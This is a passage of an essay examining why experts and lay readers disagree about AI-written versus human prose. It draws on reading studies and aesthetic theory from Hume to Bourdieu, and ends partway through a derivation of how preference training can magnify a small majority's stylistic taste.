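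Other researchers have found the same penalty for an AI label. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. In the first five, readers rated poems and stories by ChatGPT lower when they thought a machine had written them. This held for both first-person and third-person texts, and for human, animal and robot characters. Justin Berg, a co-author, says in University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* that presenting the AI as more human, or the work as a collaboration, didn't reliably reduce the penalty.

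A false AI label has a similar effect on human writing. The communication researcher Haoran Chu tested similar stories by ChatGPT and a person under different labels. He told Live Science's *We are instinctively turned off by stories labeled AI generated* that people dislike a story they believe is AI-generated, "whether it was or not". The effect may depend on genre. Appel, Malecki and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the AI label made readers less absorbed in stories set in the present but had less effect on science fiction.

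Readers' stated opinions of a labelled story may not predict their behaviour. Abel gave 654 people the beginning of a short story, labelled as written by a human or by AI, and asked how much money or work they would give to read the rest. The AI label lowered their assessment of the story but made no difference to how long they spent reading or how much they would give for the ending, even among the 36 per cent who said they valued human writing more.

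Label effects also complicate the expert results of the 2025 test, as they may have in *Art or Artifice?*. Writers who recognised AI prose may have marked it down for that reason alone. Fine-tuning removed much of what makes AI text recognisable, so the experts may have changed their minds because the prose was better or because they were less able to recognise it as AI-written. Showing expert readers identical passages under true and false labels would separate the two explanations.

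Readers who can recognize AI-written prose don't always rate it lower. In the study by Ismayilzada and colleagues, lay raters correctly identified the author as human or AI 81 per cent of the time, yet rated the AI stories higher than the human ones. The two quasi-experts were right 94 per cent of the time and rated the AI stories lower.

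## Why do the two groups choose differently?

Lay readers may read less carefully than experts, or experts may notice things that lay readers miss. Both groups may notice the same things but weigh them differently, with lay readers caring more about how easily a passage reads. Experts may also have learned to recognise AI prose and dislike it for that reason. These explanations could all be partly true, and most experiments can't separate them. The evidence best fits the idea that the two groups weigh the same things differently. Careless reading explains much of what went wrong in older crowdsourced studies, and nobody has yet separated a dislike of AI style from an ordinary dislike of clichés.

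### Careless reading

The best-known evidence about careless raters comes from *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021). At the time, researchers who built story-writing models often paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to score the stories. Karpinska and colleagues took 200 story prompts from Reddit, each with a story by a user of the site, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to write stories for the same prompts. They cut every story to at most 150 words. Crowd raters and three English teachers, who count as quasi-experts, scored the stories from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and how enjoyable they were.

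GPT-2's stories were usually grammatical but often made little sense. The table shows how far the average score for the human stories exceeded the average for GPT-2's:

| Raters | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd raters who saw one kind of story | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Crowd raters who saw both kinds side by side | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Teachers, who rated the two kinds a week apart | −0.06 | 0.65 | 1.28 | 0.73 |

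(Karpinska and colleagues had three separate crowds rate the human stories on different days. The top row uses the average of the three.)

The usual comparison, between the top and bottom rows, is unfair to the crowd. The same three teachers rated both human and GPT-2 stories, so they could compare the two from memory, while each crowd rater in the top row saw only one kind. When crowd raters saw both, the gap between their scores for human and GPT-2 stories on coherence, relevance and enjoyment grew to about two thirds of the teachers' gap. Much of the apparent difference between the groups therefore came from crowd raters having nothing to compare a story with. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a scale, while most crowd raters scored only one or two.

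Some crowd raters were careless. Amazon's records listed one of them as spending six minutes per story, but Karpinska and colleagues calculated from submission times that this rater's median was 13 seconds. On average, 42 per cent of the ratings came from people whose median was below 40 seconds. Without those people, one crowd's average score for the coherence of the human stories rose from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' 4.38. Its enjoyment score hardly changed, probably because a reader has to finish a story to know whether it holds together but can form an impression of how enjoyable it is from a few lines. This check covered only human stories, so it doesn't show whether the more careful raters would have given GPT-2's stories lower scores.

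Other researchers had similar trouble. Crowd raters who assessed stories for *STORIUM* (2020) agreed very little even about fluency, and their completion times suggested that most hadn't read the context. *The Next Chapter* (2023) found large disagreements even among raters who had passed a test of English story reading. The instructions reproduced in *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (2022) warned raters that the researchers would reject work done in under 30 seconds, which is a short time for a task that usually involved two stories.

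The teachers' preference for human stories has held up better. Karpinska and colleagues got the same result from three more teachers hired through a freelance website. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) describes another repetition, in which teachers rated the human and GPT-2 stories shuffled together. They again preferred the human ones, and only the result for grammar was doubtful.

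These results don't transfer easily to newer models. Anyone who read a GPT-2 story to the end could see what was wrong with it, but GPT-4o rarely becomes incoherent within 450 words. The 2025 test by Chakrabarty and colleagues also showed the two passages side by side, so readers could compare them directly. Chakrabarty and colleagues excluded people who rushed or used AI to write the reasons for their choices, and checked for reasons that were generic, off-topic or at odds with the choice.

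Lay readers who skim might consistently prefer AI text for its smooth prose, a preference that guessing can't produce. A person who skims can tell that the sentences run smoothly, but not whether a metaphor makes sense or an ending follows from what came before. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate AI text, cites a 2021 finding that crowd raters were more likely to judge such text by its form than by its content.

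But the general readers in the 2025 test can't all have been skimming. When they judged style, they were evenly split over the prompted AI passages but strongly favoured the fine-tuned ones, so they must have read closely enough to respond to the difference. Researchers could test the rest of this explanation by paying some lay readers to read slowly and questioning them about the passages. If carelessness causes the gap, these readers' choices should move towards the experts'.

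### The reasons readers give

In the 2026 paper on the same experiment, Chakrabarty and Dhillon compared the reasons that experts and lay readers wrote for their choices. Lay readers often said that a passage flowed well or was easier to follow. They also called passages moving, powerful or beautiful, usually without explaining why. The experts, who were writers from graduate programmes, wrote more about the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. They quoted the text more often and wrote 126 words on average, compared with 79 for lay readers.

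An expert and a lay reader disagreed about two imitations of the novelist Tony Tulathimutte, one by a human writer and one by a fine-tuned GPT-4o. In the scene, a man called Kant comes out as gay in an email to his family, friends and colleagues. The human writer told it plainly, while GPT-4o used long, joking sentences full of internet slang. The expert preferred the AI passage for its "much more idiosyncratic narrative voice" and thought the slang helped to place Kant as a millennial who spends too much time online. The lay reader found it "hard to grasp at first", "had to reread" it, and preferred the human writer's simple language.

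Both readers noticed the conversational voice, but the expert thought it was the best thing about the passage and the lay reader thought it got in the way. This suggests that the two groups value the same features differently, rather than that one group fails to notice them. Their choices also reversed the usual pattern, with the expert choosing the AI passage and the lay reader choosing the human one because it was plainer.

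Another lay reader made a similar trade-off between two passages about art and city life. This reader said the abstract style of one suited its subject but chose the other, partly because it was easier to follow. Chakrabarty and Dhillon print this comment beside one from an expert who preferred the abstract passage for the way it developed its idea. For a third pair, though, an expert and a lay reader preferred the same passage. The expert pointed to its repeated sentence structure, and the lay reader quoted a sentence about a wild berry and called it a beautiful image.

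Experts may still notice faults that lay readers miss. The scene about Kant's email by prompted GPT-4o included a simile about tarot cards predicting his fate, and two of the three experts separately objected to it. One asked what tarot had to do with the images around it. Someone who reads for the story might not check whether such a comparison makes sense.

The written reasons are weaker evidence than they look. Chakrabarty and Dhillon chose the examples, and their account of the two groups is an interpretation of what people wrote. A lay reader may also respond to voice and point of view but, without a writer's vocabulary for them, call the passage moving. Experts earned far more per comparison, which may partly explain why they wrote longer reasons. The wording of the question may have shaped the reasons too, since the lay reader who disliked the slang repeated all three qualities listed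 on the screen for readers to consider.

People can also give reasons that had little to do with their choice. In interviews after the experiment, one writer admitted to "looking primarily for just readability" and worried that they had chosen the easier passage over the more unusual one. Experts may rely on how easily a passage reads more than they say in their written reasons. But this writer had just learned that some of the preferred passages came from AI, and may have been looking for an excuse.

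### Unusual language and ease of reading

Researchers can use reading times to study what people notice without asking them to explain themselves. Literary scholars use the word "foregrounding" for language that draws attention to itself, such as an odd metaphor, a break in a grammatical pattern or a run of similar sounds. In *Foregrounding, Defamiliarization, and Affect*, Miall and Kuiken (1994) had people read a literary short story in small segments. In all four studies, readers spent longer on segments with more foregrounding and rated them as more striking and more emotional. These effects didn't seem to depend on readers' literary experience.

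If so, lay readers do notice unusual language. But Miall and Kuiken asked how striking a segment was, and a reader can find a sentence striking and still prefer a simpler one.

Ease of processing helps to explain the difference. *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure* (Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman, 2004) argues that people tend to like what they can take in easily, which is partly why they like symmetry, strong contrast and things they have seen before. It suggests two ways training could change this. Practice makes complicated works easier to take in, and experts consider the ideas behind a work as well as its surface. The first would make the slang-filled passage about Kant easier to read for an expert than for a lay reader, while under the second the expert would find it just as hard but care less.

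Most of that evidence concerns images, but how easy prose is to read also affects how people judge it. For *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006), the psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer replaced words in application essays with longer synonyms, and students thought less of the altered essays. An editor would probably have agreed with them, because such substitutions usually make prose worse. The experiment shows that lay readers penalise needless difficulty, but it doesn't show whether they also penalise difficulty that an expert would value.

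Together, these experiments suggest that unusual language slows all readers down, but lay readers tend to count the delay against a passage, while experts are more willing to accept it or even enjoy it. This is an inference, because none of these researchers had experts and lay readers choose between the same prose passages.

In the eye-tracking experiment on Russian poems, infrequent readers hurried over the ends of lines, but professional poets didn't. This gives some support to the idea that experts notice more, though differences in noticing may matter more in poetry, where the end of a line carries meaning, than in prose.

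### A preference model for each reader

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno took a more mathematical approach to the question of weighing. They reanalysed five collections of ratings by 101 readers and tried to work out from each reader's scores which features of a text mattered to that person. They proceeded as follows:

1. They measured 17 features of every text. These included sentence length, how many years of schooling a reader would need, variety of vocabulary, similarity between neighbouring sentences, range of topics, changes in sentiment and how well a small language model could predict the words.
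2. For each reader, they took every pair of texts to which the reader had given different total scores. They subtracted one text's features from the other's and recorded which text had won.
3. They trained a separate model for each reader to predict the winner from these differences. They used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Each tree asks a series of questions, such as whether one text's sentences are longer than the other's by a certain amount.
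4. They calculated how much each feature had helped the trees to separate winners from losers. This gave every reader a list of 17 importance scores.
5. They sorted the 101 lists into two clusters with an algorithm that puts similar lists together. The algorithm had no information about who the readers were.

The clusters largely matched the readers' backgrounds. Most of the business students and crowd raters fell into one, and most of the critics and professional writers into the other. The creative-writing students split between the two. The most useful features for predicting choices in the mainly lay cluster included sentence length, grammatical complexity, vocabulary and readability. In the mainly expert cluster, they included range of topics, variation in sentence length, variety of rhetorical devices and sentiment.

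Marco and colleagues also report how often readers in four of the collections favoured AI texts:

| Readers | AI texts | Human texts | Share favouring AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business students | Film synopses of about 80 words by BART-large | Synopses from public film databases | 57.6% |
| Creative-writing students | Stories by 12 models from 2023 | Stories by other writing students | 23.0% |
| Critics and scholars | Film synopses of about 600 words by GPT-4 | Synopses by Patricio Pron | 13.1% |
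| Critics and writers | Stories by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | *New Yorker* stories | 2.2% |

The share falls as the readers become more expert, but the human writers also become more accomplished, and the texts and models change. Business students might also have preferred *The New Yorker* to GPT-3.5. The fifth collection, for which Marco and colleagues give no share, suggests the texts matter a great deal. Its crowd raters mostly fell into the same cluster as the business students, but they scored human stories above those by GPT-2 and other early systems on every quality. Belonging to the lay cluster therefore doesn't make someone prefer AI prose.

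The same problem affects the clusters. A feature can help predict someone's choices only if it varies among the texts that person read. The synopses the business students read contained about one kind of rhetorical device each on average, compared with about ten in the *New Yorker* stories and their AI counterparts, so the students had little opportunity to show a taste for rhetorical variety, even if they had one. The algorithm may have separated people who read short synopses from people who read longer fiction, which happens to be roughly the same split as between non-experts and experts.

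Importance scores also don't show whether a reader likes or dislikes a feature, so a reader who loves long sentences and one who hates them can get the same high score for sentence length. Marco and colleagues inferred what each group liked from the texts it favoured. The business students tended to prefer the BART-large synopses, which had longer sentences than the human ones, so the researchers concluded that lay readers value elaborate prose as long as it remains readable. But those synopses were also more cheerful and used shorter words, and either difference may explain the preference. In the study by Chakrabarty and Dhillon, by contrast, lay readers often preferred whichever passage was easier to follow, and one complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace.

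Some of the measurements are also doubtful. The vocabulary measure divides a text's word count by a count of segments, so it can't be negative, yet the business students' synopses average −646 for the human texts and −239 for the AI ones. Marco and colleagues treat the second figure as a sign of richer vocabulary in the AI texts. Some of the business students also saw correct or incorrect authorship labels for the synopses, which may have influenced their scores.

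Some readers rated too few texts for 17 importance scores to be estimated reliably. Each creative-writing student rated 13 stories. With 17 features and 13 texts, some weighted sum of the features can reproduce almost any ranking, even a random one. Marco and colleagues tested their models on pairs left out of training, but this is a weak check if the same stories also appeared in the training pairs. If those pairs include a reader's preference for story A over B and for B over C, a model can predict that the reader prefers A to C without identifying the reasons for the preference.

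The method would be more informative if it were applied to the judgments from the 2025 test, in which experts and general readers judged the same pairs. If the two groups still formed separate clusters, differences between the texts couldn't be the reason. The current analysis is consistent with the two groups weighing qualities of prose differently, but it adds little independent support for that explanation.

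### Learned dislike of AI style

Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for signs of a learned dislike by running every passage through Pangram, a program that scores how likely a text is to be AI-generated. They tested whether the scores predicted readers' choices. In comparisons involving prompted models, experts were much less likely to choose passages with high scores. General readers did not avoid them.

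This sounds like evidence that experts reject prose they recognise as AI, but it mostly restates the original preference. Pangram flagged 97 per cent of the prompted AI passages and none of the human ones, so the score is almost another name for who wrote the passage. The published coefficients confirm this. For writing quality, moving from a score of 0 to a score of 1 multiplies the odds of a choice by

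experts: e^(−2.01) ≈ 0.13

general readers: e^(−2.01 + 2.61) = e^(0.60) ≈ 1.82

These are the same as the odds ratios the researchers had already reported for AI against human writing, 0.13 and 1.82. The analysis therefore can't show whether experts disliked the passages because they sounded like AI or because they differed from the human ones in some other way.

After fine-tuning, Pangram's scores no longer predicted rejection by experts. But Pangram flagged only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned passages, or about one of the 30. With so little variation in the scores, it would have been very hard to tell whether experts still disliked detectable prose.

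Chakrabarty and colleagues also estimated how much of the link between detector scores and expert choices was explained by three measurable features of style. Cliché density, the most important, explained 16.4 per cent of the link with prompted models and 1.3 per cent after fine-tuning, which is indistinguishable from zero. To measure it, they asked Claude 4.1 Opus to list the clichés in each passage and counted only those that two of the researchers, checking separately, both accepted. Together, the three features explained 25.4 per cent of the link with prompted models, so about three quarters of the experts' aversion remains unexplained.

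The result for clichés has several possible explanations. Experts who reject a passage full of stock phrases may be applying a standard that predates language models. Writing teachers have long objected to clichés, and avoiding them was one of the 14 tests that experts applied in *Art or Artifice?*. Lay readers may not notice clichés, or may not mind them. The estimate also doesn't prove that clichés caused the rejections, because passages with more clichés probably had other faults too.

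Experts' judgments of quality and style also correlated more strongly when the models were prompted (.64) than after fine-tuning (.39). For general readers, the correlation fell only from .52 to .45. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that experts thought the prompted passages sounded like AI and marked them down for both quality and style. But the correlation would also have been high if many of those passages were simply poor in both respects.

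The differences between models suggest that recognition of AI text isn't the whole explanation. Experts chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet's passages more than twice as often as GPT-4o's or Gemini 1.5 Pro's. The detector Pangram missed at most five of the 150 prompted passages, so it flagged at least 45 of Claude's 50. If experts rejected whatever a detector can recognise, they should have rejected Claude's passages about as often as the others. They seem to have responded to something that varied between the models, perhaps the quality of the writing or an AI style that people notice more easily in some models than in others.

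The interviews suggest that some experts expected to recognise AI prose. After learning that they had preferred AI passages, one writer said they had thought they were better at telling the difference, and another said they had always had faith that writers could. Experts with that confidence may well have marked down passages that sounded like AI to them. But recognising AI prose doesn't by itself make readers dislike it, since the lay raters in the study by Ismayilzada and colleagues usually identified the AI stories and still rated them higher.

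Researchers could edit the passages to separate experts' dislike of clichés from their dislike of machine writing. They could add typical AI clichés to human passages and remove them from AI ones, then ask experts which passage is better and which they think a machine wrote. If experts object to the clichés themselves, they should mark down the edited human passages even when they believe a person wrote them.

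## Is expert judgement of prose better, or only different?

Experts are probably better than lay readers at finding faults and effects that other readers can confirm once someone points them out. But when experts and lay readers notice the same things and weigh them differently, no experiment shows that the experts' weights are right. Philosophers, sociologists and literary scholars disagree about whose verdict should count, and some of their positions imply testable predictions.

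### Hume's true judges

The philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), gave the classic defence of expert taste. He thought that beauty exists only in the mind of the person who experiences it, so nobody's feeling about a poem can be false. But he also thought it absurd to rank the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton. His solution was that people share the same basic responses to art, but few are in a fit state to have them. A man with a fever can't judge flavours, and most readers have some comparable handicap. A true judge needs:

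- delicacy, the ability to notice small details, even in a mixture
- practice in the particular art, which includes reading an important work more than once
- comparison with other works, good and bad
- freedom from prejudice, which means ignoring any feelings about the author and taking the point of view of the intended audience
- good sense, to see how the parts of a work fit together and whether it achieves its purpose

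The joint verdict of such judges is Hume's standard of taste.

Hume illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste a cask of wine and call it good, except that one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. People laugh at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. Prose sometimes allows a similar check. For example, anyone can reread the passage with the tarot simile and see whether the experts' objection holds.

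Hume also observed that many people who would miss a fine stroke can enjoy it once someone points it out. Researchers could use this to test whether lay readers miss faults or just don't mind them. They could plant a muddled metaphor in a passage, count how many experts and lay readers find it, and then show it to those who didn't. Lay readers who then changed their choice would have missed something that matters to them, while those who saw the fault and didn't care would have different priorities.

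Hume thought some differences of taste were blameless. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. One person enjoys concise prose and another rich, ornamented prose, and Hume thought no standard could settle such disagreements. So he might not have sided with the expert who enjoyed the slang-filled passage about Kant against the lay reader who preferred plainer language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* explains that the search for a standard becomes the problem of deciding which disagreements are blameless.

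### Who picks the judges?

Critics have long accused Hume of arguing in a circle. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, sets out the version that the philosopher Peter Kivy made famous:

1. Good works of art are those that good critics approve.
2. Good critics are those who have the five qualities.
3. Critics who have the five qualities are those who approve good works of art.

Kivy thought Hume could mostly avoid circularity, because only practice and comparison require someone to have identified good art already. Good sense and freedom from prejudice are matters of reasoning, which others can check without looking at the critic's taste in art. Windsor thinks delicacy is a harder case than Kivy allowed. A delicate critic must notice fine details, like the taste of leather in Hume's wine example, and also respond to them with the right feeling. The only evidence that the feeling is right is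 the critic's judgments.

Windsor proposes starting from works that have pleased people in many countries over many centuries. Homer's poems passed this test without a panel of true judges. Critics can draw general rules from such works, then use the rules to find out whose taste is delicate. This breaks the circle if lasting popularity is evidence of quality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, however, someone must still use taste to judge whether a critic's responses are delicate enough or their comparisons the right ones.

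Experiments on prose have the same problem. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite fellowships, prizes and book contracts as evidence that their 28 writers have authority. Other experts award all of these, so the credentials mainly show that people already in the field approve of the writers. The writers do meet some of Hume's conditions on independent grounds, since they had taught undergraduate writing and judged the passages without knowing who wrote them. But nobody tested their delicacy. They were also all aged 25 to 35 and living in the United States, and all but one had attended or were attending an MFA programme. If they share a prejudice, a majority vote among three of them won't remove it.

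Even a reader who trusts such judges may not want to become one. The philosopher Jerrold Levinson, a leading defender of Hume's approach, worries that people who perfect their taste will all end up with the same preferences and lose some of their individuality. He replies that ideal critics can still have different favourites among equally good works. Riggle (2013), in *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal*, doubts that this reply preserves much individuality, but also doubts that the worry counts against the ideal. People may have good personal reasons to keep an unusual taste that are not reasons to think it is good taste.

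### Taste as a mark of social position

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued instead that privileged families and schools teach children to enjoy art that takes training to appreciate. In his view, this taste then marks them as members of their class, though they usually regard it as a natural gift. His book *Distinction* (1979) drew on surveys of French people in the 1960s, which showed that preferences in music, painting and much else followed education and class background.

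Hume thought that a person who notices more in a work of art is better placed to judge it. Bourdieu accepted that educated people can see more in a work, because they have learned the code in which it is written. But on his account, knowing a code gives nobody a reason to think that works written in it are better than others.

If Bourdieu is right, experts from different social backgrounds should have different tastes, and experts should lose interest in a style once everyone can enjoy or produce it. Background should matter much less if experts simply perceive more than other readers. The prediction about popular styles is harder to test, because experts may also have a good reason to tire of a style, such as its metaphors becoming clichés through overuse.

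The general readers in the 2025 test also had college degrees, so a difference in general education can't easily explain why they disagreed with the experts. But a writing programme may teach a narrower taste. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite *The Program Era*, in which the critic Mark McGurl describes how the programmes' slogan changed from "Show, don't tell" in the 1940s to "Find your voice" in the 1960s and 1970s. McGurl connects such principles with changing beliefs about identity, labour, gender and class. Advice that nearly reverses within a generation looks more like institutional fashion than improved perception, though teachers may have kept admiring much the same stories while the slogan changed.

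### A standard for each community

Some researchers in computational literary studies, who use statistics to study literature, don't look for a single standard. Marco and colleagues describe a 2022 paper in which Yuri Bizzoni and others take a "mild perspectivist" view. They pool judgments only within groups whose members share a profession or social position, because each group is consistent in what it calls good. Marco and colleagues apply the idea to individual readers in their own models.

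Perspectivism is good advice for collecting data because it keeps groups with different standards apart, but it is weaker as an account of whose judgment should count. A group can judge consistently by something other than quality, as the crowd raters of news summaries may have done. The boundaries between groups are also unclear, since Diederich's schools of thought probably cut across professions. An editor who gets one verdict from critics and another from book buyers still has to choose between them.

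On the consumer view, prose is good if it pleases the people it is for. Hume accepted part of this. He thought that an orator must suit a particular audience, and that a critic from another country must imagine being part of that audience. He also judged works by their purpose, which for history is to instruct and for eloquence is to persuade. By Hume's standards, a critic may therefore be wrong to mark down a thriller for spending too little time on its hero's inner life.

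The consumer view doesn't specify when to ask readers for their judgment. Hume described a florid, superficial beauty that pleases at first but soon loses its appeal, so a reader may judge the same work differently a month later. Pleasure can also be a misleading sign of quality. Sackris and Larsen argue in *The Perniciousness of Higher-Order Evidence on Aesthetic Appreciation* that people often can't tell what causes their pleasure in a work, and that the cause may have little to do with the work itself. This applies to experts as much as to lay readers.

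The four views differ most clearly in what they imply about a lay reader who gains experience:

| View | Why experts and lay readers differ | What happens as a lay reader gains experience |
|---|---|---|
| Hume | Experts notice more and have fewer prejudices | The reader's choices move towards the experts', whichever good books the reader learns from |
| Bourdieu | Experts have learned the taste of a social group | The reader's choices move towards those of whoever does the teaching |
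| Perspectivism | Each community has its own standard | The reader may join another community, whose standard is no better |
| Consumer view | The groups want different things from prose | The reader's choices may change, and the current ones are those that count |

### Looking at bad paintings for seven weeks

The most relevant experiment on experience used paintings. People tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. In a 2003 study, the psychologist James Cutting briefly showed students Impressionist paintings during lectures, with the lesser-known works appearing four times as often as the famous ones. Afterwards, these students preferred the lesser-known works more often than students who hadn't seen the slides. If familiarity is enough to change taste, expert taste might just be familiarity with what experts see.

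Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013), in *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, tested whether repeated exposure also makes people like bad art more. They used the Victorian painter John Everett Millais as their good artist and Thomas Kinkade, a very popular American painter of glowing cottages, as their bad one. They chose little-known works by Millais that roughly matched Kinkade's in subject and colour. According to the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*, over 100 students took part. One group saw some of the paintings once and others four or five times during lectures, while a control group saw none. After seven weeks, the students rated 60 images on a ten-point scale.

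The more often students had seen a Kinkade, the less they liked it. The announcements differ on Millais. In the Leeds announcement, a team member says students liked his paintings more after exposure, while *University of Tennessee lecturer investigates response to 'bad' art* (2013) reports no significant change. Both could be true if the ratings rose by an amount that chance could explain. Meskin and his colleagues think repeated viewing helped students see what was wrong with the Kinkades, such as garish colours and hackneyed imagery. Meskin compares the effect to drinking a badly made ale that seems fine at the first sip.

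This is what Hume would predict. The students had no lessons in art criticism during the experiment, yet their opinion of Kinkade moved towards the critics'. The result also counts against the idea that people come to like whatever they see most.

The evidence is still thin. Cutting points out in *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism* that one bad artist can't represent all bad art, and that the experiment needed at least two bad artists and two good ones, all from the same period. Kinkade and Millais worked about a century apart, so the students may have tired of something in Kinkade that has nothing to do with quality. Bright, busy pictures might become irritating sooner than muted ones.

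When planning further experiments, the researchers considered using the painter Armen Eloyan as an example of bad art, but dropped him because they came to like his pictures. If researchers count an artist as bad only when they themselves tire of the work, an experiment in which students also tire of it shows little more than that the two groups react alike.

The results may not apply to prose either, because a viewer can take in a painting at a glance, while a reader has to work through a passage sentence by sentence. According to Nanay's *Perceptual learning, the mere exposure effect and aesthetic antirealism*, students in this kind of experiment usually rate a picture in under a second. The philosopher Richard Wollheim spent about two hours in front of a painting before he judged it.

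Nanay also notes that these experiments measured how people respond to pictures they have already seen, not to new pictures in the same style. For AI prose, the style matters more, because few people read the same chatbot answer five times, but many read hundreds of answers that sound alike. Cutting cites a 2000 study in which people who repeatedly saw some Chinese characters came to like them more, and also came to like characters they hadn't seen slightly more. Lay readers may grow fonder of AI prose in the same way, or they may come to like it less, as viewers did with Kinkade's paintings. The readers in the 2025 test judged the passages soon after first reading them, so their choices can't show which will happen. Researchers could have lay readers judge new pairs of passages every week for several months and see whether their choices move closer to the experts'.

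### Agreement and lasting fame

Nanay suggests that critics may agree because they have seen the same films, rather than because they are responding to real quality, as Hume's defenders often argue. Many influential film critics trained in the 1960s and saw a great deal of Antonioni and Bergman. They now admire Abbas Kiarostami and Béla Tarr, whose films have similar compositions. People who preferred sitcoms grew up watching other things, and on this view neither group has to be wrong. Nanay doesn't claim to have shown that quality is an illusion, only that agreement among critics doesn't prove it is real.

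A good test would therefore compare people who acquired their expertise in different ways. If they still agree, shared exposure is less likely to be the reason. The students of creativity research rated short stories much as professional writers did, which is a little evidence of this sort, but they may just have understood the question better than other students. Nobody has run a comparable test on polished prose with, for example, editors from several countries.

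Lasting fame has a similar weakness as evidence of quality. Cutting thinks famous paintings stay famous partly because of repeated exposure, publicity, and the early decisions of collectors and museums. He doesn't deny that quality matters, but he left it out of his account because he didn't know how to measure it. School reading lists and anthologies may help keep books famous in the same way, which weakens Windsor's reply to the charge of circularity. However, the Kinkade result suggests that exposure alone may not keep a bad work popular.

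Expert verdicts don't always last. Novels that won the Booker did not stay in print longer than the others on the shortlist. Hume thought that ranking John Bunyan with the essayist Joseph Addison was as absurd as saying a molehill is as high as the peak of Tenerife. Ordinary readers already loved Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress*, and few critics today would call him the lesser writer.

### Twenty-one writers learn what they chose

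A few weeks after the 2025 test, Chakrabarty interviewed 21 of the 28 writers who had served as judges, by video for about an hour each. They learned that they had preferred passages by AI, and many were shocked. Some began to question their criteria for good writing, while others tried to explain their preference by how the models work or how machines write differently from people. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing, and some came to doubt their professional judgment. Chakrabarty and Dhillon also found writers moving towards the view that the value of writing lies in its process and intention rather than its aesthetic quality.

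The writers lost more confidence than the results justify. They had failed to recognise who wrote a passage, which is a different skill from judging how good it is. They had also agreed with one another about most of the passages from fine-tuned models, so they were applying a shared standard. The test does undermine the belief that good prose, by that standard, must come from a person.

The change of criteria is harder to interpret. Hume would have called it prejudice to think less of a passage after learning who wrote it. Yet people reasonably value a letter more because a friend wrote it, and a reader may value a novel as one person's attempt to tell the truth about something. A blind test can't measure this kind of value, which depends on who wrote the text and not on how good its sentences are.

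Bourdieu's theory would also predict the change. When outsiders learn to produce what an elite admires, the elite starts to admire something the outsiders can't produce. The writers had a motive to do this, because they saw AI as a threat to their livelihoods. But people also change their minds honestly when they meet a new case, and the two are hard to tell apart in an interview. The study had no comparison group of writers who learned that they had preferred human passages, and the interviewer had also run the experiment. Chakrabarty and Dhillon could learn more by having the writers judge the same passages blind a second time. If the writers made the same choices, the interviews would have changed their theory of good writing but not their taste.

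The blind choices matter more than the later interviews in deciding how much authority experts should have. When an expert points to a dead metaphor or an inconsistent point of view, a lay reader can check for the fault, and the fault is still there after the reader learns that a machine wrote the passage. Experts have less authority when they can only report a preference, and less still if that preference depends on who wrote the passage.

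### Which standard for which job

Experts are the right people to find faults in a manuscript, because the author can check each objection against the text. They are also a sensible choice, preferably as a panel, for selecting a literary magazine's stories, because its readers want someone experienced to look for good stories on their behalf.

Patients' judgment of a leaflet on how to take a medicine matters more than a novelist's. But asking patients which version they prefer is a poor substitute for testing whether they take the right dose, because they may prefer one that reads smoothly but leaves out a warning they need.

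Genre fiction suits the perspectivist approach. People who read fifty romances a year know what has become stale in the genre, which a poetry editor or an occasional reader would probably not notice. Their verdict is a good guide only for other romance readers.

Bourdieu's theory is useful wherever expert taste decides who gets a prize, a grant or a place on a writing course, though it can't show which of two texts is better. An organiser who takes it seriously would hide the applicants' names, recruit judges from different backgrounds, and check whether those judges favour different applicants.

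## What does preference training do when raters disagree about prose?

After preference training, a style that only a small majority of raters prefer can dominate what a model writes. If lay readers make all the choices and pick one style 57 per cent of the time, the standard formula predicts a model that uses that style about 95 per cent of the time. If experts who dislike the style make a tenth of the choices, the predicted share is still about 85 per cent. Real models do become more uniform during training, but crowd taste is only one possible cause. In some of the best-documented models, AI judges made many of the choices.

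### From choices to scores

Developers usually fit a reward model with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns scores into the chance of winning a comparison:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

P(A beats B) is the probability that a rater chooses text A over text B, r_A and r_B are the two texts' scores, and exp(x) means e, about 2.718, to the power x. Texts with equal scores each win half the time. If a share p of the raters choose A, the scores that fit best satisfy

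r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

where ln is the natural logarithm. A share of 57.4 per cent puts A ahead by 0.30, and a share of 26.5 per cent puts it behind by 1.02.

The language model then learns to write texts that score highly. A model trained on the score alone can drift into text that the reward model rates highly and people dislike. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the original model, meaning the version before preference training. Suppose the original model uses style A for a share q0 of its texts and style B for the rest. Training looks for the new share q that gives the highest value of

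q × r_A + (1 − q) × r_B − β × [q ln(q / q0) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) / (1 − q0))]

The first two terms are the average score. The bracket is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the model keeps its original shares and grows as they change. The number β sets the weight of the penalty. At the best value of q, a tiny change in q makes no difference to the total, and solving for that point gives

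q / (1 − q) = q0 / (1 − q0) × exp((r_A − r_B) / β)

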